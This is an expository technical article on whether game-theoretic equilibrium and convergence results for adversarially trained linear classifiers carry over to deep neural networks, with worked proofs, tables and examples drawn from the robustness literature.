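# Whether game-theoretic equilibrium results for linear models extend to deep neural networks

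## Adversarial training as a game between an attacker and a classifier

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. An algorithm alters the training inputs to raise the classifier's loss (a number that measures how wrong its predictions are), the classifier trains on the altered inputs, and the algorithm then computes new alterations against the updated classifier. Researchers can model this procedure as a game in which one player picks the alterations, the other picks the classifier, and whatever one gains the other loses. For linear classifiers, which predict from a weighted sum of the input features, they can prove a good deal about how this game ends. In practice, though, people use adversarial training on deep neural networks, which stack many layers of nonlinear units, and several steps in the proofs for linear classifiers don't carry over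 to these networks. The evidence is mixed on whether the conclusions still hold.

### Adversarial examples and the measurement of robustness

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a model give a wrong answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, by shifting each pixel value by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

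The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a given norm. Most work on images uses the l-infinity norm, which limits the change to each pixel value separately. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, meaning the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of test inputs it classifies correctly without an attack, and its robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under the strongest attack within the budget. Nobody can be sure of having found the strongest attack, so RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, it lists a network with ordinary training at 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The top entry, an adversarially trained network, has 93.68%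 clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. A published robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. For example, one model on the list scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a different attack.

Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on clean inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the robust models on the leaderboard with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related architecture. The robust models were less accurate on clean inputs by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

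### The min-max objective

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Let θ stand for the weights of the network, (x, y) for an input with its correct label, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

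The inner maximum represents the attack, which finds the allowed change to each input that increases the loss most for fixed weights. Training then minimizes this worst-case loss, averaged over the data, by adjusting the weights.

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the budget, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, moves every pixel by a small fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has left the allowed range:

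$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where Π is the pulling back. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against seven such steps. It reached 87.3% clean accuracy, and 45.8% when they attacked it with twenty.

Training methods have changed less than robustness scores. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the network now at the top of the leaderboard. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), they start from the same objective and use ten PGD steps, but add a loss that balances clean against perturbed inputs and train a much larger network with 300 million synthetic images. Extrapolating from their runs, they expect robust accuracy to level off near 90% regardless of how much computation is used, in part because some perturbations within the budget change an image so much that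 people no longer agree with its label.

### Equilibria and the order of moves

In a zero-sum game two players share one payoff f(w, δ). The defender picks w to make it small and the attacker picks δ to make it large. Here w is a classifier, δ is a rule that assigns a perturbation to every input, and f is the average loss. A best response is the choice that is optimal for one player while the other's choice stays fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a pair (w\*, δ\*) from which neither player gains by deviating alone:

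$$f(w^*, \delta) \le f(w^*, \delta^*) \le f(w, \delta^*) \quad \text{for all } w, \delta.$$

An equilibrium is pure if each player makes a single choice, and mixed if the players randomise. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits first, anticipating the other's best response.

Even a game with two options per player shows why these distinctions matter. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) studies an attacker who cannot see the target network and so computes the perturbations on a surrogate network. Each player chooses between an ordinary ("undefended") network and one built to be robust ("defended"). The entries below are the percentages of images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, that the target misclassified under one such attack.

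| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the defender deploys a defended network, the attacker's best response is a defended surrogate, which yields 36.41 rather than the 30.01 from an undefended one. The defender then does better with an undefended network (34.84), the attacker switches to an undefended surrogate (58.16), and the defender returns to a defended network (30.01). In every cell, one player can do better by switching, so the game has no pure Nash equilibrium, and alternating best response, in which each player in turn answers the other's last choice, cycles through the four cells forever.

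A mixed equilibrium does exist. The defender deploys the undefended network with a probability q that leaves the attacker indifferent between the two rows:

$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1-q),$$

which gives q = 0.2153. The same calculation for the attacker gives an undefended surrogate 5.28% of the time, and the expected error is 36.07%.

Without randomisation, the outcome on ImageNet depends on who moves first. A defender who commits first picks the defended network and has an error of 36.41%, while an attacker who commits first can guarantee an error of only 34.84%. With the same attack on CIFAR-10, both players choose defended networks, neither gains by switching, and the error is 29.47% whoever goes first. The players in these games choose only between two broad categories of network, so the 1.57-point advantage of moving second on ImageNet doesn't show how large the advantage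 would be if they chose individual weights and pixels.

Such trouble does not arise in convex-concave games, where the payoff is convex in the minimiser's choice and concave in the maximiser's. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, and concave if the line never runs above it. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2021) cites a 1958 theorem by Maurice Sion that guarantees these games a pure Nash equilibrium if the payoff is continuous and each player's set of choices is convex, closed and bounded. The order of moves then makes no difference to the value, so min max equals max min. Variants of gradient descent can also find an approximate equilibrium efficiently.

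Outside this class, a smooth payoff may have no pure equilibrium. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives the example f(x, y) = sin(x + y), where one player chooses x to minimize f and the other chooses y to maximize it. Wherever the gradient of f is zero, f curves the same way in x as in y, so any such point that is a minimum in x is also a minimum in y, where the second player wants a maximum.

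A Stackelberg equilibrium exists under much weaker conditions than a pure Nash equilibrium. Jin and colleagues point out that it is enough for the payoff to be continuous and the sets of choices to be closed and bounded. They also argue that adversarial training, in its standard formulation, is a sequential game in which the classifier moves first and the attacker second, and the min-max objective describes exactly that game. The Nash equilibrium still matters because training alternates between the two players. Alternating best response can settle only at a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, which is a pure Nash equilibrium. If the game has none, the objective still has a solution, but alternating best response never settles.

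### The worst-case perturbation of a linear classifier

Take two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a classifier that predicts the sign of $w^\top x$. The margin $y\,w^\top x$ is positive when the prediction is correct. A perturbation changes the margin by

$$y\,w^\top\delta = \sum_i y\,w_i\delta_i .$$

The attacker controls each term of this sum separately, and with $|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$ no term can fall below $-\varepsilon|w_i|$. Every term reaches that floor at once when

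$$\delta = -y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w),$$

and the margin then drops by exactly $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where the l1 norm $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. With weights (2, −1, 0.5), a budget of 0.1 and a label of +1, the perturbation is (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) and the margin loses 0.35.

The input x does not appear in the formula, so the same perturbation is the worst one for every member of a class. Its effects add up over the coordinates, so imperceptible changes to hundreds of pixels can change a prediction. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model (logistic regression) to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under this attack, which could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the pixel range.

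Putting the formula into the objective removes the attacker altogether. What remains is

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(y\,w^\top x - \varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)\big],$$

where ℓ is a loss that falls as the margin grows. The penalty sits inside the loss, unlike in ordinary l1 regularisation, which adds it on the outside. It therefore stops mattering for inputs that the classifier gets right by a wide margin. For the usual choices of ℓ the whole expression is convex in w, and standard optimisation methods solve it.

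Even so, the linear game is not convex-concave. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023), the loss is convex in the perturbation, but Sion's theorem requires it to be concave. The paper's results on its Symmetric Linear Adversarial Robustness (SLAR) game therefore rely on the closed-form attack and on assumptions about the data.

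### What breaks for a deep network

In a deep network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on the values of the others, so the attacker can no longer choose each pixel's change separately, and the best attack has no formula. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues is the nearest substitute. It treats the loss as linear around the input and takes a single step of ε times the sign of the gradient. This gives the exact best attack for logistic regression but can be badly wrong for deep networks. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against it at large budgets overfitted to its perturbations and had no robustness against PGD.

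Complexity theory suggests that no efficient exact method exists. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that even approximating the worst-case output is NP-hard for networks only four units wide, when the network runs repeatedly on its own output. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that exact verification remains hard when random noise is added to the weights, under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms. Both theorems concern the hardest networks someone could construct, so the networks that training produces may be easier to analyse.

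The loss is also non-concave in the perturbation, so PGD can stop at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima it found lay far apart but had nearly the same loss values. They concluded that PGD is about as good as any attack that relies on gradients, but acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could exist. Later testing mostly supports this conclusion. RobustBench reports 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack for the CIFAR-10 model it lists from their paper, not far below the 45.8% they reported.

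The defender's loss is non-convex in the weights, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best ones. There is also no proof that each training step moves in a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem shows how to find such a direction from the gradient at the worst-case perturbation, but it requires a smooth loss and an exact maximiser, and usually neither condition holds for deep networks. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

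Finally, the two players may be optimizing the wrong quantity. The defender cares about errors, but the error count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so both players use a smooth surrogate loss such as cross-entropy. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, show how this can mislead the attacker. With ten classes, one perturbation might leave the correct class barely ahead at just over 10% probability, and another might put it just behind a single rival at slightly under 50%. The cross-entropy is about 2.3 in the first case and 0.7 in the second, so the attacker prefers the first, although only the second causes an error. This cannot happen with two classes, as in the linear theory, because cross-entropy and the error count then both get worse as the margin shrinks.

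### Robust and non-robust features

Much of the theory describes classifiers by the features they use. A robust feature is a property of the input that still predicts the label after any perturbation within the budget. A non-robust feature predicts the label on clean data, but the attacker can cancel or reverse that relationship. Suppose a feature averages +0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker can push each average well past zero, and a classifier that relies on the feature would be wrong more often than right. In the SLAR game, a feature is defined as non-robust if the absolute value of its class average is at most ε.

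*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) applied the idea to deep networks, arguing that adversarial examples arise because standard datasets contain many predictive but brittle patterns. For images, nobody has a list of features with known averages, so researchers have to take features from a trained network. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), for instance, treats each unit in the network's second-to-last layer as a feature. Other papers criticize the 2019 account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are useful in the way ordinary image features are, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes "adversarial bugs", perturbations that exploit a weakness of one set of weights without using any feature of the data.

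### Three questions

Asking whether the linear results extend to deep networks runs together three questions.

1. *Existence.* Does the game have a Nash equilibrium, and is it pure or only mixed?
2. *Robustness.* Is the classifier at equilibrium robust, in the sense of having high robust accuracy or of ignoring non-robust features?
3. *Convergence.* Does adversarial training, as people run it, reach the equilibrium?

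Balcan and colleagues prove that the SLAR game has a pure equilibrium and that its classifier puts no weight on non-robust features, but also that alternating best response can fail to converge. A favourable answer to one question does not guarantee a favourable answer to the others. The ImageNet game above has an equilibrium, but the defender misclassifies 36% of the images at that equilibrium, and alternating best response never reaches it.

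## Proofs for a linear classifier: a robust equilibrium that alternating play can miss

The proofs for the SLAR game are short enough to follow step by step, and most depend on what happens to a single non-robust feature when the two players take turns.

### The game

In the SLAR game, feature i has average $y\mu_i$ in the class labelled y, so its two class averages are equally far from zero on opposite sides. The feature is non-robust if $|\mu_i| \le \varepsilon$. The features are independent given the label but can otherwise have any distribution, whereas earlier analyses typically assumed they were Gaussian.

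The defender picks the weights w, the attacker may shift every feature by up to ε, and the payoff is a regularised hinge loss:

$$U(\delta,w)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;1-y\,w^\top(x+\delta(x,y)))\big]+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2 .$$

The hinge loss is zero for inputs with a margin of 1 or more and rises linearly as the margin falls below 1. The second term, with λ > 0, penalises large weights.

Balcan and colleagues model adversarial training as alternating best response in this game. In each round, the attacker computes the worst-case perturbation, $-y\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, from the defender's latest weights. The defender then chooses the weights that minimise U against that perturbation.

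### Why the weights on non-robust features change sign

Suppose a feature has μ = 0.01, the budget is 0.02, and the defender gives the feature a positive weight. The attacker shifts it by −0.02y, so its average in class +1 moves from 0.01 to −0.01, and the defender refits with a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the original feature by +0.02y, which makes its average 0.03, and the defender goes back to a positive weight. The perturbed average keeps alternating between −0.01 and 0.03.

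The defender fits all the weights jointly, so it takes a proof to show how the sign of a feature's average constrains the sign of its weight. Suppose the perturbed feature has average ym with m ≤ 0, but the defender still gives it a positive weight $w_i$. The features are independent, so this average is ym whatever values the other features take. Since the hinge loss is convex, Jensen's inequality then implies that replacing the feature by its average cannot raise the expected loss. The average adds $w_i m \le 0$ to the margin, so deleting it can't raise the loss either, and the deletion also removes the penalty of $\lambda w_i^2/2$. A weight of zero is therefore strictly better than any positive weight. By the same argument, the best weight is at least zero if m ≥ 0 and exactly zero if m = 0.

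The cycle appears in a game with one feature, where x = 0.01y for every input, ε = 0.02 and λ = 0.01. If the average of yx after the attack is m, the defender minimises $1 - mw + 0.005w^2$ by choosing w = 100m. On clean data m = 0.01, so the defender picks w = 1. The attacker's reply makes m = −0.01, so the defender switches to w = −1. The next attack makes m = 0.03 and the defender switches to w = 3, after which the weight alternates between −1 and 3 forever.

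### The non-convergence theorem

With more features, sign changes alone don't rule out convergence, because the weights could shrink towards zero as their signs alternate. Balcan and colleagues exclude this possibility for a family of distributions with one robust feature and d non-robust features. The robust feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and the non-robust features have averages between 0 and ε.

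Their proof has two parts. They show that in every round the non-robust features carry at least a share

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{(1-\varepsilon)^2+\sum_j(\mu_j+\varepsilon)^2}$$

of the squared weights, and that the length of the weight vector stays above a positive constant. A non-robust weight that is positive in one round is zero or negative in the next, and vice versa, so each round moves the weight vector by at least the combined length of its non-robust part. That distance never shrinks to zero, and the weights cannot converge.

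The theorem holds only under certain conditions. In its simplified form, the budget must exceed twice the average of every non-robust feature. If the features' standard deviations are at most $\sigma_{\max}$, with $\sigma_{\max} \ge 1$, the robust feature must also be unreliable enough that

$$p<1-\frac12\left(\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{M}+\frac{\lambda}{2M^2}\right)-\frac12\sqrt{\frac{2}{\lambda}}\,\sigma_{\max},\qquad M=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j\mu_j^2}.$$

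The last term requires strong regularisation (λ above 5.6 when p = 0.7 and $\sigma_{\max}$ = 1), and the terms in M require many non-robust features.

The number of non-robust features needed depends on how fast M grows. Balcan and colleagues write that M grows as O(d), which is misleading. M is the square root of a sum of squares, so with equal averages it is μ√d. Their conclusion still holds because M grows without limit, but it requires many more features. With p = 0.7, $\sigma_{\max}$ = 1 and λ = 10, the condition requires M to be about 9.9. If each average is 0.01, that takes roughly 970,000 non-robust features, compared with about 1,000 if M grew in proportion to d. The full version of the theorem uses a weighted average of the actual variances and can hold with fewer features.

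The guaranteed share also falls as features are added. For a million non-robust features with μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, it is about 0.1% of the squared weights. A share that size is enough to prevent convergence, but it doesn't prove that the classifier depends heavily on those features.

### The equilibrium

The attacker could end the cycle by using less than the full budget. In the example with μ = 0.01, a shift of −0.01y moves the average to zero, so the defender has no reason to prefer either sign.

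Balcan and colleagues build their equilibrium on this idea. For simplicity, let every $\mu_i$ be positive. The attacker shifts each robust feature by the full $-y\varepsilon$ and each non-robust feature by only $-y\mu_j$, and the defender plays the best response to that perturbation. Every non-robust feature then averages zero, so by the result above it gets zero weight. The robust features keep a positive average of $\mu_i - \varepsilon$, so their weights are zero or positive. Given these weights, the attacker can't increase the loss by changing the perturbation. The shift to the robust features is already the most harmful one the budget allows, and changing the non-robust features doesn't affect the loss because they have no weight. Neither player can do better alone, so this is a pure Nash equilibrium.

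The classifier at equilibrium is also unique. Suppose $(\delta_u, u)$ and $(\delta_v, v)$ are both equilibria. Applying the definition of equilibrium four times gives

$$U(\delta_v,u)\le U(\delta_u,u)\le U(\delta_u,v)\le U(\delta_v,v)\le U(\delta_v,u).$$

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. In particular, u and v do equally well against $\delta_u$. Since u is a best response to $\delta_u$, v is too. The penalty makes U strictly convex in the weights, so there is only one best response, and u = v. The attacker's part of the equilibrium need not be unique.

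Since the equilibrium constructed above gives non-robust features zero weight, uniqueness implies that every equilibrium does. Balcan and colleagues also prove this directly, by asking what the defender would gain from deleting a non-robust weight $w_i$ at a supposed equilibrium. The difficulty is that some inputs have a margin above 1 even under the worst attack. The attacker is indifferent about how to perturb those inputs and may have done anything to them. Working through the cases, they show that deletion lowers the expected hinge loss by at least

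$$|w_i|\,(\varepsilon-|\mu_i|)\;\mathbb{P}(\text{the other features leave a worst-case margin of at most 1}).$$

This product is never negative, and deleting the weight also lowers the penalty, so the defender would gain by deleting it and the supposed equilibrium is not an equilibrium. This step also relies on independence, which allows the expectation to be split into the product.

A classifier that ignores non-robust features can still have low robust accuracy if the remaining features predict the label poorly. If every feature is non-robust, as in the one-feature game, the equilibrium classifier gives every feature zero weight, so its predictions carry no information about the label.

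Alternating play can also leave the equilibrium after reaching it. If the defender holds the equilibrium classifier and the attacker responds with the usual formula, the attacker doesn't perturb the features with zero weight, because sign(0) = 0. Their averages return to 0.01, and the defender can lower the loss by using them again. In the one-feature game, the weight goes from 0 to 1, then to −1 and 3, and the cycle resumes. Setting sign(0) to +1 or −1 would not help, because the averages would still be nonzero (−0.01 or 0.03). To keep the defender at the equilibrium, the attacker has to shift these features by half the budget, but it gets the same payoff from a range of other shifts.

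The existence result also depends on how the attacker's payoff is defined. Pinot and co-authors prove that a similar game has no pure equilibrium when the attacker avoids perturbations that leave the prediction unchanged.

### Optimal adversarial training

Optimal adversarial training (OAT) avoids the alternation by minimising the worst-case loss directly. With the hinge loss and the penalty, the problem is

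$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;1-y\,w^\top x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1)\big]+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2 .$$

The attack now changes with the weights as the defender optimises, so the defender never fits to an outdated perturbation. In the one-feature game, the objective near zero is $1 - 0.01w + 0.02|w| + 0.005w^2$. Its slope is at least 0.01 to the right of $w = 0$ and at most $-0.03$ to the left, so the minimum is at zero.

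Balcan and colleagues prove that OAT gives zero weight to non-robust features in every SLAR game. Such a feature adds at least $|w_i|(\varepsilon - |\mu_i|)$ on average to the expression inside the hinge. This amount is never negative, so the Jensen argument shows that setting the weight to zero lowers the objective.

OAT finds the equilibrium classifier. Let (δ\*, w\*) be an equilibrium. The worst-case loss of any other classifier w is at least U(δ\*, w), since δ\* is one of the attacks allowed against it. That is at least U(δ\*, w\*), which is the worst-case loss of w\*. So w\* minimises the OAT objective, and strict convexity makes it the only minimiser.

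The kink in $|w|$ at zero also explains why the attacker shifts the feature by only half the budget. At the kink, the term 0.02|w| can have any slope between −0.02 and 0.02. A slope of 0.01, which corresponds to the attacker shifting the feature by 0.01, exactly cancels the −0.01 from the feature's average.

Kinks of this kind also appear in the Lasso, a regression method that adds an l1 penalty to the loss and sets many weights exactly to zero. In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) note that training against l-infinity attacks yields sparse weights in the same way. They also show that the kinks slow down ordinary gradient descent, so that the guaranteed error after k steps shrinks only as 1/√k. They therefore replace the l1 term with a separate variable constrained to be at least as large as the term. This makes the objective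 smooth, and projected gradient descent then improves the rate to 1/k, or 1/k² with momentum. The reformulation is for the linear problem, and they leave its extension to neural networks for later research.

### One gradient step for each new attack

Mądry and colleagues train deep networks by computing perturbations for a batch of inputs, taking one gradient step on the weights, and then computing new perturbations for the next batch. Alternating best response would instead refit the network after each attack.

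Danskin's theorem makes it possible to work out what such a step does. In the form used by *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient of the objective at the maximiser. For losses that are convex in the weights, the version needed here has a one-line proof. Let F(w) be the largest value of f(w, δ) over all allowed perturbations, let δ\* be an exact worst-case perturbation for w, and let g be the gradient of f in the weights with δ\* held fixed. For any other weights v,

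$$F(v)\;\ge\; f(v,\delta^*)\;\ge\; f(w,\delta^*)+g^\top(v-w)\;=\;F(w)+g^\top(v-w).$$

The first inequality holds because δ\* is also a permitted attack on v, and the second because f is convex. So g is a subgradient of F, the slope of a plane that touches F at w and never rises above it. If f is the payoff of the SLAR game, F is the OAT objective, so one gradient step against each fresh, exact attack is a subgradient step on that objective.

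For an input whose margin under attack is below 1, the hinge loss on the perturbed input has gradient $-y(x - y\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w))$, which equals $-yx + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. The OAT loss has the same gradient for that input. The procedures start to differ only at the next step, when OAT updates the attack and alternating play continues against the old one.

In the one-feature game, if the defender starts at w = 1 with a step size of 1 and takes one step per attack, the weight falls to about zero after 69 steps and then stays between −0.01 and 0.03. With 100 steps per attack, the weight swings between about −0.6 and 1.9. As the defender takes more steps against each attack, the swings get closer to those under full best responses, which run between −1 and 3.

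Although g is a subgradient, a single step that uses it can raise the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) shows that a step using the gradient at an optimal adversarial example can do this at any learning rate, contrary to a corollary in the paper by Mądry and colleagues. It happens at the equilibrium of the one-feature game, w = 0, where the formula leaves the input unperturbed and a gradient step moves the weight to a positive value with a higher worst-case loss. In a convex problem, shrinking the step size over the course of training solves this. The same remedy is not guaranteed to work for deep networks, but how much the problem matters in practice is unclear. Latorre and colleagues derived a corrected update that made some networks with smooth units more robust early in training. Standard PGD training still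 did better on networks with the more common ReLU units and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues could not explain why.

Other proofs for linear classifiers also show that the size of the defender's update matters. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) studies data that a linear classifier can separate, with attacks limited in Euclidean length. In one version of adversarial training, the defender refits after every attack, choosing any classifier that separates the clean data and all past adversarial examples. Even with two training points, the margin can stay small for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the dimension. This happens in the worst case, when every refit produces a poor separator.

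If the defender takes gradient steps instead, the number of rounds needed is only polynomial. Charles and colleagues give an explicit bound for a variant of the Perceptron, an early learning rule that updates only on mistakes. For inputs of length at most 1, the variant stops after at most

$$\left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{\gamma-\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

updates, where γ is the largest margin any linear classifier can reach, and the final classifier withstands every attack within the budget on the training data. With γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, that is 25 updates.

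*Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) shows that under Euclidean attacks, the weights converge in direction to the classifier with the largest margin. After T steps, the error in direction is of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/log T for training on clean data.

Adversarial training in practice is thus closer to OAT than to alternating best response. The non-convergence theorem describes a defender who optimises fully against each attack before the attacker responds. The standard procedure for deep networks doesn't do this, so the theorem gives little reason to expect them to cycle in the same way. OAT's guarantees don't automatically carry over to deep networks either, because the proof requires exact attacks and a loss that is convex in the weights.

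### Experiments with linear classifiers

Balcan and colleagues first compared the two procedures on synthetic data. The data have one robust feature, which agrees with the label 70% of the time, and 2,000 non-robust features, each with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The budget is 0.02. They adapted the distribution from one that Tsipras and co-authors had used to show that robustness can reduce accuracy.

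On clean data, the weak features together predict the class almost perfectly. In class +1 their sum averages 20, with a standard deviation of 0.45. An attacker who shifts each feature by 0.02 moves that average to −20. The results after training on 10,000 examples were as follows.

| Training procedure | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating training | 100% | 0% |
| OAT | 70% | 70% |

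The 70% for OAT matches the reliability of the robust feature. The alternating model's weights kept fluctuating from round to round, while the OAT model's weights were more stable.

This run illustrates the theorem's mechanism but doesn't meet its conditions. The budget is exactly twice the mean of the non-robust features, but the simplified theorem requires more than twice. The regularisation, at λ = 0.01, is also far too weak, because the last term of the full condition is at least 4.3 and p would have to be negative to satisfy it. These conditions are sufficient for non-convergence but may not be necessary, so the fluctuations are consistent with the theorem but don't test it.

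The perfect clean accuracy also suggests that the trained defender was not playing exact best responses. An exact best response to an attack on positive weights would put negative weights on the 2,000 features and get nearly every clean input wrong, so clean accuracy would swing between about 100% and 0%. Balcan and colleagues observed larger positive weights than negative ones, which fits a defender that had only partly adapted to each attack.

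They then trained linear classifiers to tell 0s from 1s in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, taking five gradient steps per round. With a budget of 64/255, OAT reached a robust accuracy of around 80% by the tenth round, when alternating training was at 20%. The alternating model's weights also moved almost three times as far between rounds as OAT's. At 96/255, robust accuracy was around 50% for OAT and 0% for alternating training. Both fell to 0% at 128/255. As Mądry and colleagues point out, a budget of more than half the pixel range lets the attacker turn any image into the same uniform grey.

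Varying the number of gradient steps per round gave the most informative result for deep learning. With one step, alternating training and OAT had similar robust accuracy. The robust accuracy of alternating training was about 10% lower with two steps and almost 20% lower with three, while OAT improved slightly with more steps. Danskin's theorem predicts the match at one step, because the two procedures then compute the same gradient, though Balcan and colleagues call it surprising. For linear models, the pattern extends beyond the assumptions of the paper's own theorem, since the pixels of a digit are not independent given the label.

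### Which proof steps need which assumptions

The results above rely on different parts of the set-up, and a deep network would not violate all of them in the same way.

| Assumption | Where the proofs use it |
|---|---|
| The classifier is linear | The attack has a formula, and it shifts all inputs of a class equally, so the features remain independent afterwards |
| The class averages are symmetric around zero | One rule, a shift of −yμ, brings both averages of a feature to zero, and the sign of the average fixes the sign of the weight |
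| The features are independent given the label | The Jensen step can replace one feature by its average without regard to the others, both in alternating play and in OAT, and the direct proof of robustness can split an expectation into a product |
| The hinge loss is convex | Removing a feature's random variation cannot raise the loss |
| The penalty on the weights is positive | Deleting a useless weight strictly lowers the loss, and each perturbation has exactly one best response, which makes the equilibrium classifier unique |
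| Both players find exact best responses | The signs of non-robust weights reverse in every round |
| The players know the true data distribution | Zero averages and independence hold exactly, whereas in a finite sample they hold only approximately |
| Non-robust features are numerous, regularisation is strong, and the robust feature is unreliable | The weights on non-robust features stay away from zero, which only the non-convergence theorem needs |

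Independence is probably the hardest of these assumptions to give up. Without it, applying the robustness theorem can lead to the wrong classifier. Suppose $x_1 = y + z$ and $x_2 = z$, where $z$ is +2 or −2 with equal probability regardless of the label. The second feature averages zero in both classes, so it counts as non-robust. But a classifier that ignores it is right only half the time, because $z$ determines the sign of $x_1$. Using both features solves the problem, since $x_1 - x_2$ equals $y$ exactly. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 per feature can reduce that margin from 1 to no less than 0.8, so the classifier with weights (1, −1) has 100% robust accuracy. Neighbouring pixels in an image share much of their variation, so a robust image classifier may well need features that look useless individually.

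The definition of a non-robust feature is also specific to linear models. Balcan and colleagues discuss an alternative in their appendix, under which a feature is non-robust if the attacker can make its distributions in the two classes nearly coincide. The two definitions can disagree. A feature whose class averages are 2.1ε apart is robust under the SLAR game's definition, even if a shift within the attacker's budget would make the distributions almost identical. Now suppose a feature is always 0 in one class and is +1 or −1 with equal probability in the other. Both averages are zero, so the feature is non-robust in the SLAR game, and a linear classifier cannot separate the classes using it alone. A network with one hidden layer can compute the feature's absolute value and separate the classes despite any attack with a budget below 0.5. Zero reliance on features with small class averages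 would therefore be the wrong test of a robust equilibrium for a deep network.

Balcan and colleagues make no claim about deep networks. They acknowledge that PGD and stochastic gradient descent may not find the exact best responses their analysis assumes, and they leave OAT for models without a closed-form attack, such as neural networks, to future work.

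## How other predictions from linear and Gaussian models fared on deep networks

The SLAR game is one of several simple models that researchers have used to study adversarial training. Some of the others are older, and there are now enough robust deep networks to check their predictions. As predicted, deep networks lose clean accuracy and benefit from more data. Larger networks have also been more robust, although one theory suggested the opposite.

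### The conflict between accuracy and robustness

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes inputs with one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each weak feature comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. With p = 0.95, the strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy. The average of the weak features has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so with η = 3/√d its mean is three standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time.

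An attacker with a budget of 2η can shift every weak feature by −2ηy, which gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the opposite class. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean error e, linear or not, then has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e .$$

To prove the bound, let a be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature agrees with the label, and b its error rate on the other clean inputs. The clean error is pa + (1−p)b. After the attack, an input whose strong feature agrees with its label looks like a clean input from the opposite class whose strong feature disagrees with its label. The classifier gets the attacked input right only if it would have got that clean input wrong, which has probability b. The same argument gives probability a for the remaining inputs, so accuracy under this attack is pb + (1−p)a, which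 is at most the bound when p ≥ 1/2.

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. These limits hold even with unlimited data, so the theorem suggests that deep networks will lose clean accuracy when they become robust, however many images they train on.

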